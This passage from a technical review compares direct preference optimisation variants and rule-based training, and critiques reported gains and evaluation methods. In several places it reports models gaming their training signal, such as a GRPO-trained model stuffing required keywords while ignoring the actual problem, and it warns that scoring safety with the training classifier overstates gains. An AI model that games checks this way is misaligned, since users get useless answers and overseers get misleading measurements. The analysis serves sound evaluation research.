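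A list can also carry the size of differences if annotators or a judge supply a probability for each response in place of a rank. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, train the policy to match such probabilities. Their method, λ-DPO, starts with a separate distribution $p_k$ over the responses for each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, and averages them with weights $w_k$ that add up to one:

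$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid x)\Big)\log\frac{e^{\beta\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\rho_j}}\right].$$

The loss is lowest when the policy's implied choice probabilities equal the averaged ones. If the target for three responses is 60, 30 and 10 per cent and beta is 0.1, the log-ratio gap should be 6.9 between the first two and 11.0 between the last two. These target gaps are finite, unlike those of a single strict ranking. Each example requires the log-probabilities of every response on the list, so longer lists take more compute per step.

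Sun and colleagues draw the weights at random during training and claim that a user can later choose a trade-off by changing them, without retraining. The loss as written doesn't support this, because the policy never receives the weights as input, so changing them after training has no effect on its output. Since the loss is linear in the weights, drawing them uniformly at random gives the same average loss as fixing them all to be equal.

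On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, λ-DPO's average accuracy over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning was 1.0 to 4.8 points above DPO's. The other baseline, SimPO, also uses pairs. On the smallest Llama model, DPO averaged 43.7 per cent, compared with 45.5 to 45.8 per cent for lists with a single criterion and 46.2 per cent for an equal mixture of four criteria. Lists with a single criterion therefore gave most of the gain. The mixture's lead over them depends on one benchmark, WSC273, which has only 273 questions. Without it, all four single-criterion runs have a higher average than the mixture. No experiment compares λ-DPO with DPO on all the pairs from the same lists, so the listwise loss may have added nothing beyond the benefit of the extra responses.

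### DGPO: forward and reversed questions

In *DGPO*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use groups to teach a model which direction to reason in. They took 817 mathematics problems and had a language model write a reversed version of each. For example, one problem asks for the average of all three-digit palindromes, which is 550, and its reverse gives the average and asks for the sum. A second model wrote three solutions to each original and reversed question. For each question, its own three solutions are the preferred group, and the three solutions to its counterpart are the dispreferred group.

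DGPO uses no reference model. A small added network, the consistency head, estimates the probability $d(y)$ that a response matches the direction of the question, along with the variance $v(y)$ of that estimate. With $a(y)$ as the average log-probability per token, the preferred group's score is

$$A^+=\tau\log\sum_{y\in G^+}\exp\left(\frac{a(y)}{\tau}+\log d(y)-v(y)\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how far the likeliest responses dominate the sum. The dispreferred group's score $A^-$ has the same form, with its own $\tau$ and with $1-d(y)$ in place of $d(y)$. The main loss is $-\log\sigma\big(k(A^+-A^-)\big)$ for a scaling factor $k$. Training took one to four hours on four A6000 processors, not counting the cost of generating the problems and solutions.

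The dispreferred solutions are correct answers to a different question. The loss therefore rewards answering the question asked, which a model can often do by tracking which quantities appear in the question. It doesn't train the model to distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, DGPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 22.0 to 24.7 per cent. The best of three DPO variants, β-DPO, reached 22.9. DGPO's lead comes from AIME-25, a competition with 30 problems, of which DGPO solved three and the DPO variants solved none. On the other four benchmarks, β-DPO averaged 28.6 per cent and DGPO 28.4. Over three runs, DGPO's AIME-25 score was 6.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 11.1. Plain supervised training on solutions to the reversed problems, from the same starting point, averaged 25.2 per cent over the five benchmarks, higher than DGPO.

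DGPO clearly beat ordinary DPO in one setting, where both started from a model that Deng and colleagues had already fine-tuned on both kinds of question. DGPO raised the model's average from 23.1 to 25.3, while DPO lowered it to 20.4.

The ablations give little support to grouping itself. Without the consistency head, *DGPO* reports an average of 21.8 per cent, slightly below the untrained model. Adding more reversed questions per problem lowered the base model's average and made almost no difference to a post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B. Deng and colleagues didn't vary the number of solutions in each group, so the results can't show whether three solutions are better than one.

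### Can the loss fall without better ordering?

All of these methods rely on the assumption that lowering the loss will make the model order responses correctly. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that this is not generally guaranteed for DPO's loss and other standard losses. The order here is that of the responses' implicit rewards, not of their probabilities under the policy.

The theorem assumes that the model can order any single pair correctly and that it can give every response the same implicit reward, as it does before training. It also assumes that some pairs contain two responses so similar that no parameter setting can separate their rewards by more than a tiny amount.

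Suppose the data consist of one such pair, and the largest possible difference in implicit reward is 0.01. The untrained model has a loss of 0.693 and fails to order the pair. The best possible model orders it correctly, but its loss is still 0.688. A model can therefore have a loss within 0.005 of the optimum and get every pair wrong.

In the ICML 2026 summary of *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong conclude that a model can appear to perform perfectly on the loss while ranking responses incorrectly. This claim goes further than the theorem, which concerns a loss close to the lowest the model can reach rather than a loss close to zero. Under DPO, a misordered pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.07, at most about 10 per cent of pairs can be misordered.

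The assumption about inseparable pairs is also doubtful for language models. A network that can scale up its outputs without limit can separate any two responses it orders correctly. Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss is reliable for such a network if the set of pairs is finite and the labels are noiseless, consistent and possible for the network to satisfy. The negative result matters most when training can change the model only slightly, as with small adapters, and when responses are nearly the same.

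Their remedy is a margin that, unlike SimPO's fixed one, grows with the difference between the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-\tau\,\text{dist}(y^+,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The distance can be computed from text embeddings or from the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other. In the running example with a $\tau$ of 2, a distance of 0.05 raises the gradient weight from 0.378 to 0.401, while a distance of 0.8 raises it to 0.750.

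Mohri and Zhong say a margin is necessary for consistency, but adding one doesn't fix the problem in the one-pair example. Their bound for losses with a margin contains an extra term for margins that the model can't reach. With a margin of 1, that term alone allows an error of 99 per cent. The theorem for structure-aware margins also covers a version, not shown in the formula above, that divides each pair's loss by a factor depending on its margin.

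SA-DPO won 58.5 per cent of head-to-head comparisons of generated answers. It uses the same two responses per prompt as DPO, so the number of responses can't explain the gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in implicit reward exceeded the target margin for 72 per cent of test pairs with SA-DPO, compared with 63 per cent with SimPO and 58 per cent with DPO. However, this measure favours a method trained to meet such margins.

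The distance between two responses also doesn't always reflect how much their difference matters. Two medical answers that differ only in whether the dose is 10 or 100 milligrams are almost identical as text, so SA-DPO would require very little separation between them.

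## Can rules and logic be written into the training signal?

A program can often check whether a response obeys a rule, such as a limit on a medicine's dose. Researchers have tried to add rules to preference training by writing logical formulas into the loss and by using automatic checks to build the training pairs.

### From a formula to a loss

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, treat "this response is valid for its prompt" as a proposition and use the policy's probability for the response as the probability that the proposition is true. Formulas can then relate the two responses in a pair, such as "if the dispreferred response is valid, so is the preferred one".

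*Weighted model counting* computes the probability that such a formula is true. It lists every combination of true and false for the propositions, weights each by the probabilities of its parts, and adds up the weights of those in which the formula holds. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.2, and the two propositions are treated as independent.

| Preferred response valid | Dispreferred response valid | Weight |
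|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.32 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 |
| No | No | 0.48 |

The implication fails only when the dispreferred response is valid and the preferred one is not, so its probability is 0.88. The stricter formula "only the preferred response is valid" has a probability of 0.32. A formula's *semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.128 for the implication and 1.139 for the stricter formula. Minimising this loss makes the policy more likely to satisfy the formula.

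Richardson and colleagues mostly work in the opposite direction, looking for the formula behind an existing loss. A single formula is often not enough. Contrastive preference optimisation, leaving aside its supervised term, compares 0.4 with 0.2 directly. Both totals include the row in which both responses are valid, whereas a formula and its negation never share a row. The paper therefore describes each loss by a *preference structure* with three parts:

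- The core formula $F$ states what should hold.
- The conditioning constraint $K$ determines which rows count at all.
- The additive constraint $A$ picks out rows that count both for and against the formula.

Writing $W$ for the weighted count, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{W\big((F\lor A)\land K\big)}{W\big((\neg F\lor A)\land K\big)}\right).$$

In this example, $F$ is the implication and beta is 1. If $K$ requires exactly one response to be valid and $A$ is empty, only the two middle rows count. The implication's probability is then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.727, and the loss is ORPO's preference term. If $K$ requires at least one valid response and $A$ contains the row in which both are valid, the probability is 0.667 and the loss is the contrastive preference optimisation loss. The two methods therefore share a core formula and differ only in the rows they count.

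DPO needs two more propositions, which state whether each response is valid under the reference model. Part of its core formula requires that if the preferred response is valid under the reference model and the dispreferred one is valid under the policy, the preferred one is valid under the policy too. Richardson and colleagues admit that DPO's conditioning constraint is hard to justify from first principles. IPO has the same preference structure as DPO but uses a squared function instead of a logistic one. The logic therefore describes which quantities a loss compares, but not how strongly the loss changes the policy.

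### Searching 4.3 billion losses

With four propositions, the table has 16 rows. Each row can count for the formula, against it, both ways or not at all, so there are $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible preference structures. This is an upper bound on the number of DPO-like losses, most of which are probably useless. For example, swapping "for" and "against" in any sensible loss produces one that trains the policy in the wrong direction.

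Logic can help a developer rule out bad candidates before training. The table below uses the implication as the core formula throughout and compares the original policy with one that makes both responses a quarter as likely.

| Rows that count | Loss | Probability at 0.4 and 0.2 | Probability at 0.1 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | New | 0.880 | 0.955 |
| Exactly one response valid | ORPO | 0.727 | 0.679 |
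| At least one valid | New | 0.769 | 0.690 |
| At least one valid, with "both valid" counted both ways | Contrastive preference optimisation | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When the loss counts all rows of the truth table, the policy can satisfy the implication by making both responses invalid, which is likelihood displacement. In Richardson and colleagues' training runs, this loss drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero. The known losses prevent this by excluding the row in which neither response is valid.

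These calculations also depend on using average probabilities per token, as the experiments did. Whole responses have such tiny probabilities that using them instead would make the unconstrained implication almost certainly true under any policy, and its loss would have almost no gradient.

In a small case study, Richardson and colleagues tested four new losses by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by contrastive preference optimisation. The best new loss won 52.0 per cent of comparisons, and the unconstrained implication won 46.0 per cent. However, ties counted as wins for the new loss, and they had also used the same reward model to help choose the training settings. The study shows that the method can produce a usable loss, but not that the loss improves on contrastive preference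 optimisation.

These formulas concern which responses are valid and cannot refer to their content, such as a dose or a drug. The labels still determine which response the loss favours. A semantic loss for a rule about content would need the total probability of all responses that obey the rule. Like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO, that sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling a few responses and checking each one is much easier.

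### Pairs built from rule checks

*Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which each formatting rule comes with a short Python function that returns true or false. A response passes only if every function returns true. Passing responses are used as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Each DPO pair then contains a passing response and a failing one. The passing response is always preferred, as the compliant response is in SafeDPO's relabelled pairs.

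Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints*, apply the idea to songs. Their model writes a melody as text, giving a syllable, a pitch and a duration for each note. Five checks test whether:

- a program can parse the output;
- the syllables match the lyrics;
- the melody avoids repeating the same pitch too often;
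- the notes have plausible lengths, with a longer one at the end;
- every pitch lies within an ordinary singer's range.

The model generated several melodies for each of 20,000 lyrics, and the checks sorted them without any human labelling. About 90 per cent of the resulting data consisted of pairs. The rest came from lyrics for which every melody broke a rule, so no pair could be formed. Meng and colleagues used these failures in a second training stage, which they describe as KTO, but its loss lacks KTO's reference point and is printed with the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, it equals the loss used in negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, up to a constant factor.

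On unseen lyrics, violations of all five rules fell, and the two stages together reduced them more than either did alone. Before this training, most errors involved note length or vocal range. Ten listeners with musical backgrounds rated the final model's melodies 3.42 out of 5, close to the 3.50 they gave to human-written ones. They didn't rate the model from before preference training, so their scores don't show how much the rules contributed. Similarity to human melodies gives a rough idea, with the match in pitch rising from 27.0 to 33.9 per cent for Chinese lyrics but only from 30.4 to 32.4 per cent for English.

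A developer can also build preference pairs by deleting rules from the prompt. *MuSC* (2025) drops about 30 per cent of the constraints from a complex instruction and treats the response to the shortened version as dispreferred. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for planning tasks, with a method called constraint-aware DPO. The preferred response is a correct plan written with the full prompt, and the dispreferred one is a plan written with the constraints removed. Training then compares the two plans under the full prompt, so the policy should learn what difference the constraints make.

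Qi and colleagues tested constraint-aware DPO on BlocksWorld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks under fixed physical rules. Qwen3-8B initially failed 68.8 per cent of the 500 test problems. Ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect plans reduced this to 48.6 per cent, and constraint-aware DPO reduced it to 46.2 per cent with the same number of pairs. The 2.4-point difference is small for a test of this size, although constraint-aware DPO stayed ahead as the number of pairs varied. Performance fell again at 3,200 pairs, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the model's own responses. The method also picks the dispreferred plans at random without checking them, so some may be valid, and those pairs would teach the policy to avoid a good plan.

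CARL's larger gains come from its reinforcement learning version, which uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that scores each new response against the average of its group. CARL adds a reward for how much the policy's output probabilities change when the constraints are removed from the prompt. On TravelPlanner, which asks for itineraries that respect budgets and preferences, the share of plans meeting every constraint rose from 45.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 56.1 per cent with CARL. A policy could also earn the added reward by reacting to the constraints and breaking them, so the ordinary task reward, which checks the plan, has to steer the policy towards meeting them.

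### Making the instruction matter

When preference pairs are made by deleting a constraint, the response generated without it is always dispreferred, so a policy might learn to avoid some unrelated feature of those responses. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing a constraint and training on both versions of the instruction. For example, one prompt might ask for at most 100 words and the other for at least 80. A 60-word response is then preferred under the first prompt and dispreferred under the second, and a 150-word response is the reverse. Favouring short answers in general would help with one pair and hurt with the other, so the policy has to use the instruction to do well on both.

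Each change is planned so that the set of responses allowed by the new instruction contains the original set, lies inside it, partly overlaps with it or has nothing in common with it. Leaving out any one of these relationships lowered the share of test prompts on which the model obeyed every rule from 90.7 per cent to between 82.9 and 85.9 per cent.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of the checks. Li and colleagues had a language model write a separate function for each constraint and compared the results with a benchmark's official checks on 108 responses. The separate functions misjudged 15 responses, compared with 34 for a single function covering the whole instruction and 33 for a language model acting as judge. In all 15 cases, the separate functions rejected a compliant response. The judge also accepted four responses that broke a rule, and such a response could end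 up as the preferred one in a preference pair.

When a rule concerns only a few tokens, the loss can be restricted to those tokens. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the language model Ling, uses pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, and computes the DPO loss only on the formatting. If the loss covered the whole response, training could also lower the probability of sound reasoning in the dispreferred response. All seven scores listed for this extra training stage rose, by 0.4 to 6.6 points.

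### Before and after training

Two benchmarks allow a comparison between how well models follow rules seen in training and how well they follow new ones. IFEval has 25 types of checkable instruction, such as length limits or required keywords. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to these types and built IFBench, which has 58 others, including one that requires two statements for every question in the response.

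The table shows failure rates in per cent. The Qwen and Llama results are from Li and colleagues, who trained on other IFEval prompts. The Tülu results are from Pyatkin and colleagues, whose training rules also included IFEval's rule types. None of these runs trained on IFBench's test rules.

| Starting model | Training | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
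| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | 28.8 | 9.3 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 19.4 | 12.0 | 77.5 | 63.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | DPO | 27.2 | 23.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | GRPO | 27.2 | 14.2 | 79.3 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after earlier DPO | DPO | 18.9 | 20.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after earlier DPO | GRPO | 18.9 | 10.4 | 74.5 | 69.4 |

Qwen's failures on familiar types of rule fell from 31 of 108 prompts to 10. On the unfamiliar types in IFBench, it still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Llama improved more on the unfamiliar rules than on the familiar ones, but it also failed on most IFBench prompts. Training Qwen on IFBench's own training rules, which differ from its test rules, lowered its failure rate on the test only to 65.1 per cent.

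How the pairs are constructed matters a great deal. Li and colleagues took preferred responses from DeepSeek v3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen, but this does not alone explain Qwen's improvement. Pairing DeepSeek's passing responses with Qwen's failing ones left an IFEval failure rate of 24.3 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for the full method. The stronger model may still be important, because the failure rate was 23.1 per cent when the policy generated its own responses during training.

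The Tülu rows compare DPO with GRPO on the same prompts, rules and checks. GRPO was 9 to 10 points better on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points better on IFBench, which has 300 prompts, so the smaller gap could be chance. GRPO's lead may be partly because each DPO pair needs at least one response that meets every rule. Of the responses that did, 54 per cent were for prompts with one rule and only 2 per cent for prompts with five. The DPO pairs therefore came mostly from easy prompts, whereas GRPO could also train on hard ones.

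DPO may also have been too constrained to change the policy much. Pyatkin and colleagues set beta to 5, which is 50 times the usual default. That would keep the policy very close to the reference model unless their loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens. The slight rise in IFEval failures in the fifth row is also uncertain, because they describe only the scores after training as strict, and the scores before training may use a different measure.

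Models can follow a familiar rule less well even when only its numbers change. In another GRPO experiment, models trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included the lower range.

A policy can also learn to obey rules at the expense of the task. When Pyatkin and colleagues asked a GRPO-trained model to solve a pricing problem using certain keywords and a minimum number of words, it kept repeating the keywords and ignored the problem. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 had fallen from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for general quality raised the score to 31.6, but some of the improvement in following rules was lost. Preference pairs labelled only by rule checks carry the same risk, because a useless answer that passes the checks is preferred to a helpful one that fails them.

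### What training leaves to generation

Writing a formula into the loss changes how training uses a preference, while checking responses against rules adds information about what the responses contain. Neither guarantees that the trained model will follow the rules, because it still assigns some probability to responses that break them.

Recent models still break formats stated only in the prompt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested whether nine of them could match a fixed data structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped 640 answers in code-block markers, which made them invalid. Removing the markers fixed 45 per cent, but the rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake 41 times, and removing the markers fixed all but four.

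During generation, grammar-constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the required format. In *The Format Tax* (2026), it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent across six open models and four formats. The remaining failures may be outputs cut off by a length limit. Accuracy on the underlying reasoning problems fell from 57.3 to 55.7 per cent. The technique suits rules that a program can apply token by token, such as matching brackets, but it can't check whether a travel plan makes sense.

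For other rules, a program can check the finished response and request another if the first fails. *TUR-DPO* (2026) used such a check because its variant of DPO increased formatting errors. When a response lacked a final answer, a simple validator either sampled another response or extracted the answer from the text. This raised accuracy on school mathematics from 62.8 to 65.3 per cent. If the system withholds every response that fails, no detected violation reaches the user, but violations that the check misses still can.

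Training reduces the number of attempts needed to pass this kind of check. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, the improvement on IFBench from 26.5 to 34.9 per cent would cut the average number of attempts from 3.8 to 2.9. But Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models fail on the same hard prompts. Sampling again may never produce a compliant answer to those prompts, so the system needs something else to return.

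## Do the reported gains over standard DPO hold up?

A paper that introduces a new preference loss almost always reports a gain over DPO. Most of these gains shrink or disappear when other researchers run the methods on the same data and tune them equally well. But these comparisons mainly measure response quality, so they can't refute a method meant to reduce constraint violations.

### Twenty losses in one codebase

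In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the losses were tested in the same codebase, OXRL, with the same optimiser. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Li trained with five random seeds per loss and tested on 1,319 new problems. With 19 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026.

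| Loss | Accuracy (%, mean ± spread over seeds) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 ± 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 ± 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 ± 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 51.4 ± 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 ± 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9 ± 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 ± 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 ± 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

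No alternative was significantly better than DPO by the corrected standard. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher than DPO. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

This doesn't show that the losses are equally good. With five seeds, a loss with the same spread between seeds as DPO would need a true gain of about 8 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the corrected threshold, not the one point that Li states. ORPO and DPO-Positive may well be better than DPO on this task. Li also estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one point, which is hard to reconcile with averages that range from 45.8 to 53.9 per cent even without the two worst losses. The results do make it unlikely that alternatives to DPO are generally better, since eleven scored above it and eight below.

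Li later found that the code had never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds used the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. Li fixed this and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2 to 49.1 per cent and SimPO's from 43.4 to 38.7. It is unclear how far the fault affects the 20-loss comparison, because Li reports that 12 of the losses finished with identical values for all five seeds, yet the accuracies vary between seeds for every loss.

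SimPO's poor result may also reflect its settings. Li aimed to use each method's published defaults, but lists a beta of 0.1 for SimPO, whose inventors recommend 2 to 2.5. With a margin of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, a pair's gradient weight stays above one half until the preferred response leads by 5 units of log-probability per token, which would make its tokens about 148 times as likely, on average, as those of the rejected response. At a beta of 2, the weight falls to one half at a lead of 0.25. Li's settings therefore give almost equal weight to every pair, whether or not the policy already orders it correctly.

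With the same settings, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters, scoring 85.8 per cent to DPO's 83.9. Li presents this as a reversal caused by scale. But Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the seeds, so each method effectively has one run, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. SimPO's lead also depends on a strict check of the answer's format. Under a more lenient check, DPO scored 85.0 per cent and SimPO 81.0. Format matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7 per cent under the strict check and 62.9 under the lenient one.

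The differences were also confined to the task used in training. Five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but by at most 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems.

### What tuning does to the ranking

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned each loss separately, which Li did not do. They tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each of eight losses, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On summaries of Reddit posts, models trained with seven of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 90 to 93 per cent of comparisons.

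The differences were larger on general instructions. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first four losses depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The last four are pointwise, meaning they raise the preferred response's score and lower the dispreferred response's score independently.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
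| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO, without its supervised term | Pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT, without its supervised term | Pointwise | 13.5 |

The intervals for DPO and SimPO overlap, so no alternative clearly beat DPO, but the pairwise losses did better as a group than the pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap on every measure. The Mistral results followed the same pattern. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of both responses to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order.

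Their experiments also include a fairly clean test of adding supervised training to a preference loss. Starting from the same fine-tuned Llama model, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 13.4 per cent with its supervised term and 24.1 per cent without it, about the same as DPO's 23.4. The supervised term seems to have hurt ORPO's performance more than its use of odds did. In Li's test, however, ORPO came first. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions alone also beat DPO, by 54.4 to 49.1 per cent, so copying good answers was evidently useful. Whether a supervised term helps probably depends on how much the model can still learn by imitation.

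An earlier study, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024), also found little difference between well-tuned methods. It used about 86,000 GPU hours to tune DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO on safety and helpfulness data. At their best settings, the three methods' average scores were within about 0.05 of each other, with DPO at 1.6. SimPO's responses won 51.1 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO's, and DPO's won 47.5. DPO's win rate fell to 44.3 per cent when the study compared the methods' 75th-percentile runs instead. SimPO was therefore easier to tune, which is an advantage for a developer who can only do a few runs.

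The hyperparameter search covered 24 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO but only five values of beta for DPO. Trying more settings raises a method's best score even if the method is no better. If two methods are equally good and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 24 runs will beat the best of five by about 0.8 points on average.

An untuned baseline can distort a comparison much more. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3 with plain DPO at many combinations of learning rate and beta. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was about 295 Elo points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5 per cent of comparisons between the two. DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.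 A new loss could therefore appear to double DPO's benefit if its inventors compared it with a badly tuned DPO run.

Copying settings from another paper doesn't replace tuning the DPO baseline. Mahadik and colleagues found that on one preference dataset, a beta of 0.01 gave the best overall results at every model size. This was the lowest value in their grid and a tenth of the usual default. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the settings chosen on the first were the worst of the nine tested at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. The study used one training seed per setting, so some of the variation is noise, but a fixed default for DPO is clearly not a fair baseline.

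### DPO against online reinforcement learning

In Li's comparison, switching from DPO to online reinforcement learning made more difference than most changes to the loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 54.4 for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1 for DPO. GRPO learned from new, automatically checked answers, whereas DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. GRPO also used about eight times as many GPU hours, and its advantage almost disappeared on MATH, where the scores were 26.6 and 26.5 per cent. At half a billion parameters, DPO was ahead by 1.5 points. Li couldn't run reinforcement learning on the two larger models.

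In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. In their dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They attribute PPO's advantage partly to likelihood displacement, which PPO limits by estimating its KL penalty from the policy's own responses.

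The results were more extreme on competition programming problems, where PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while DPO reduced it to zero and the model wrote meaningless code. That looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO was also sensitive to its settings. On an easier set of programming problems, the initial version of PPO lowered the pass rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent, and three changes to the procedure raised it to 44.4.

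Training on new responses accounts for part of PPO's lead over DPO. On dialogue, DPO's average reward rose from 0.611 to 0.678 when Xu and colleagues repeated DPO on the policy's own responses, labelled by a reward model. PPO reached 0.718. Repeated rounds didn't close the gap on programming, where the DPO models still did worse than the supervised ones.

### How gains get inflated

Relative percentages can make modest gains look large. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12.0 per cent relative improvement in win rate over another variant, AlphaDPO. If AlphaDPO's win rate were 30 per cent, the gain would be 3.6 points. Unified Preference Optimization's 60 per cent improvement over KTO was a gain of 12 points. For reward scores, relative percentages mean almost nothing because the zero point is arbitrary. Ahrabian and colleagues report that SimPO's best average score was 2.7 per cent above DPO's. If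 the reward model added 10 to every score, the same difference would be about 0.4 per cent.

Another problem is that model judges tend to score longer answers higher, so a loss that makes a policy wordier can appear to improve it. AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate to correct for this, but many other tests don't. *AdaDPO* (2026) handles the problem more carefully than most papers. It reports the best of 16 settings for both its own method and DPO, and acknowledges that its Arena-Hard results can't fully separate length from quality. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 42.9 per cent and AdaDPO 41.5, with overlapping intervals.

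A second judge model helps reveal quirks of the first. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same nine DPO settings. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.90. At 0.6 billion, it was −0.27, so the choice of judge could determine which setting looked best. Judges that agree may still share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

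Unified Preference Optimization's toxicity results have a more direct fault, because the paper uses the same classifier to train the policy and to measure its safety. If a model gives 200 harmful answers and the classifier detects 180 of them, training against it might remove 160 of those 180 and none of the 20 it misses. Measured harm would fall by 89 per cent, from 180 to 20, while true harm would fall by 80 per cent, from 200 to 40. The classifier would then miss half of the remaining harmful answers, up from a tenth, so its score would become less reliable as the model appeared safer.

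Repeated evaluations of the same model give different scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from a project that develops fully open models, evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. If two models get one AlpacaEval run each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A reported AlpacaEval gain of one or two points from single runs is therefore weak evidence, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

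### A fair test of a constraint

Neither Li's 20 losses nor the eight that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared include a method with a limit on cost, such as SACPO or PD-DPO. Quality alone would also be the wrong measure for such a method, because a limit that affects the solution lowers the highest reward the policy can reach. A constrained method should therefore score below well-tuned DPO on that reward even if it works perfectly. The comparisons do cast doubt on the common claim that a modified loss also improves responses in general.

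Xu and colleagues' safety experiment shows why a test needs both measures. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the Safe RLHF data and scored the results with that project's published reward and cost models, which they had not used in training. They report helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model released with Safe RLHF.

| Method | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.12 | 52.1 |
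| DPO | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| DPO, repeated rounds | −2.96 | 99.9 |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5 |

On safety alone, repeated DPO and PPO are nearly equal, but PPO's answers are much more helpful.

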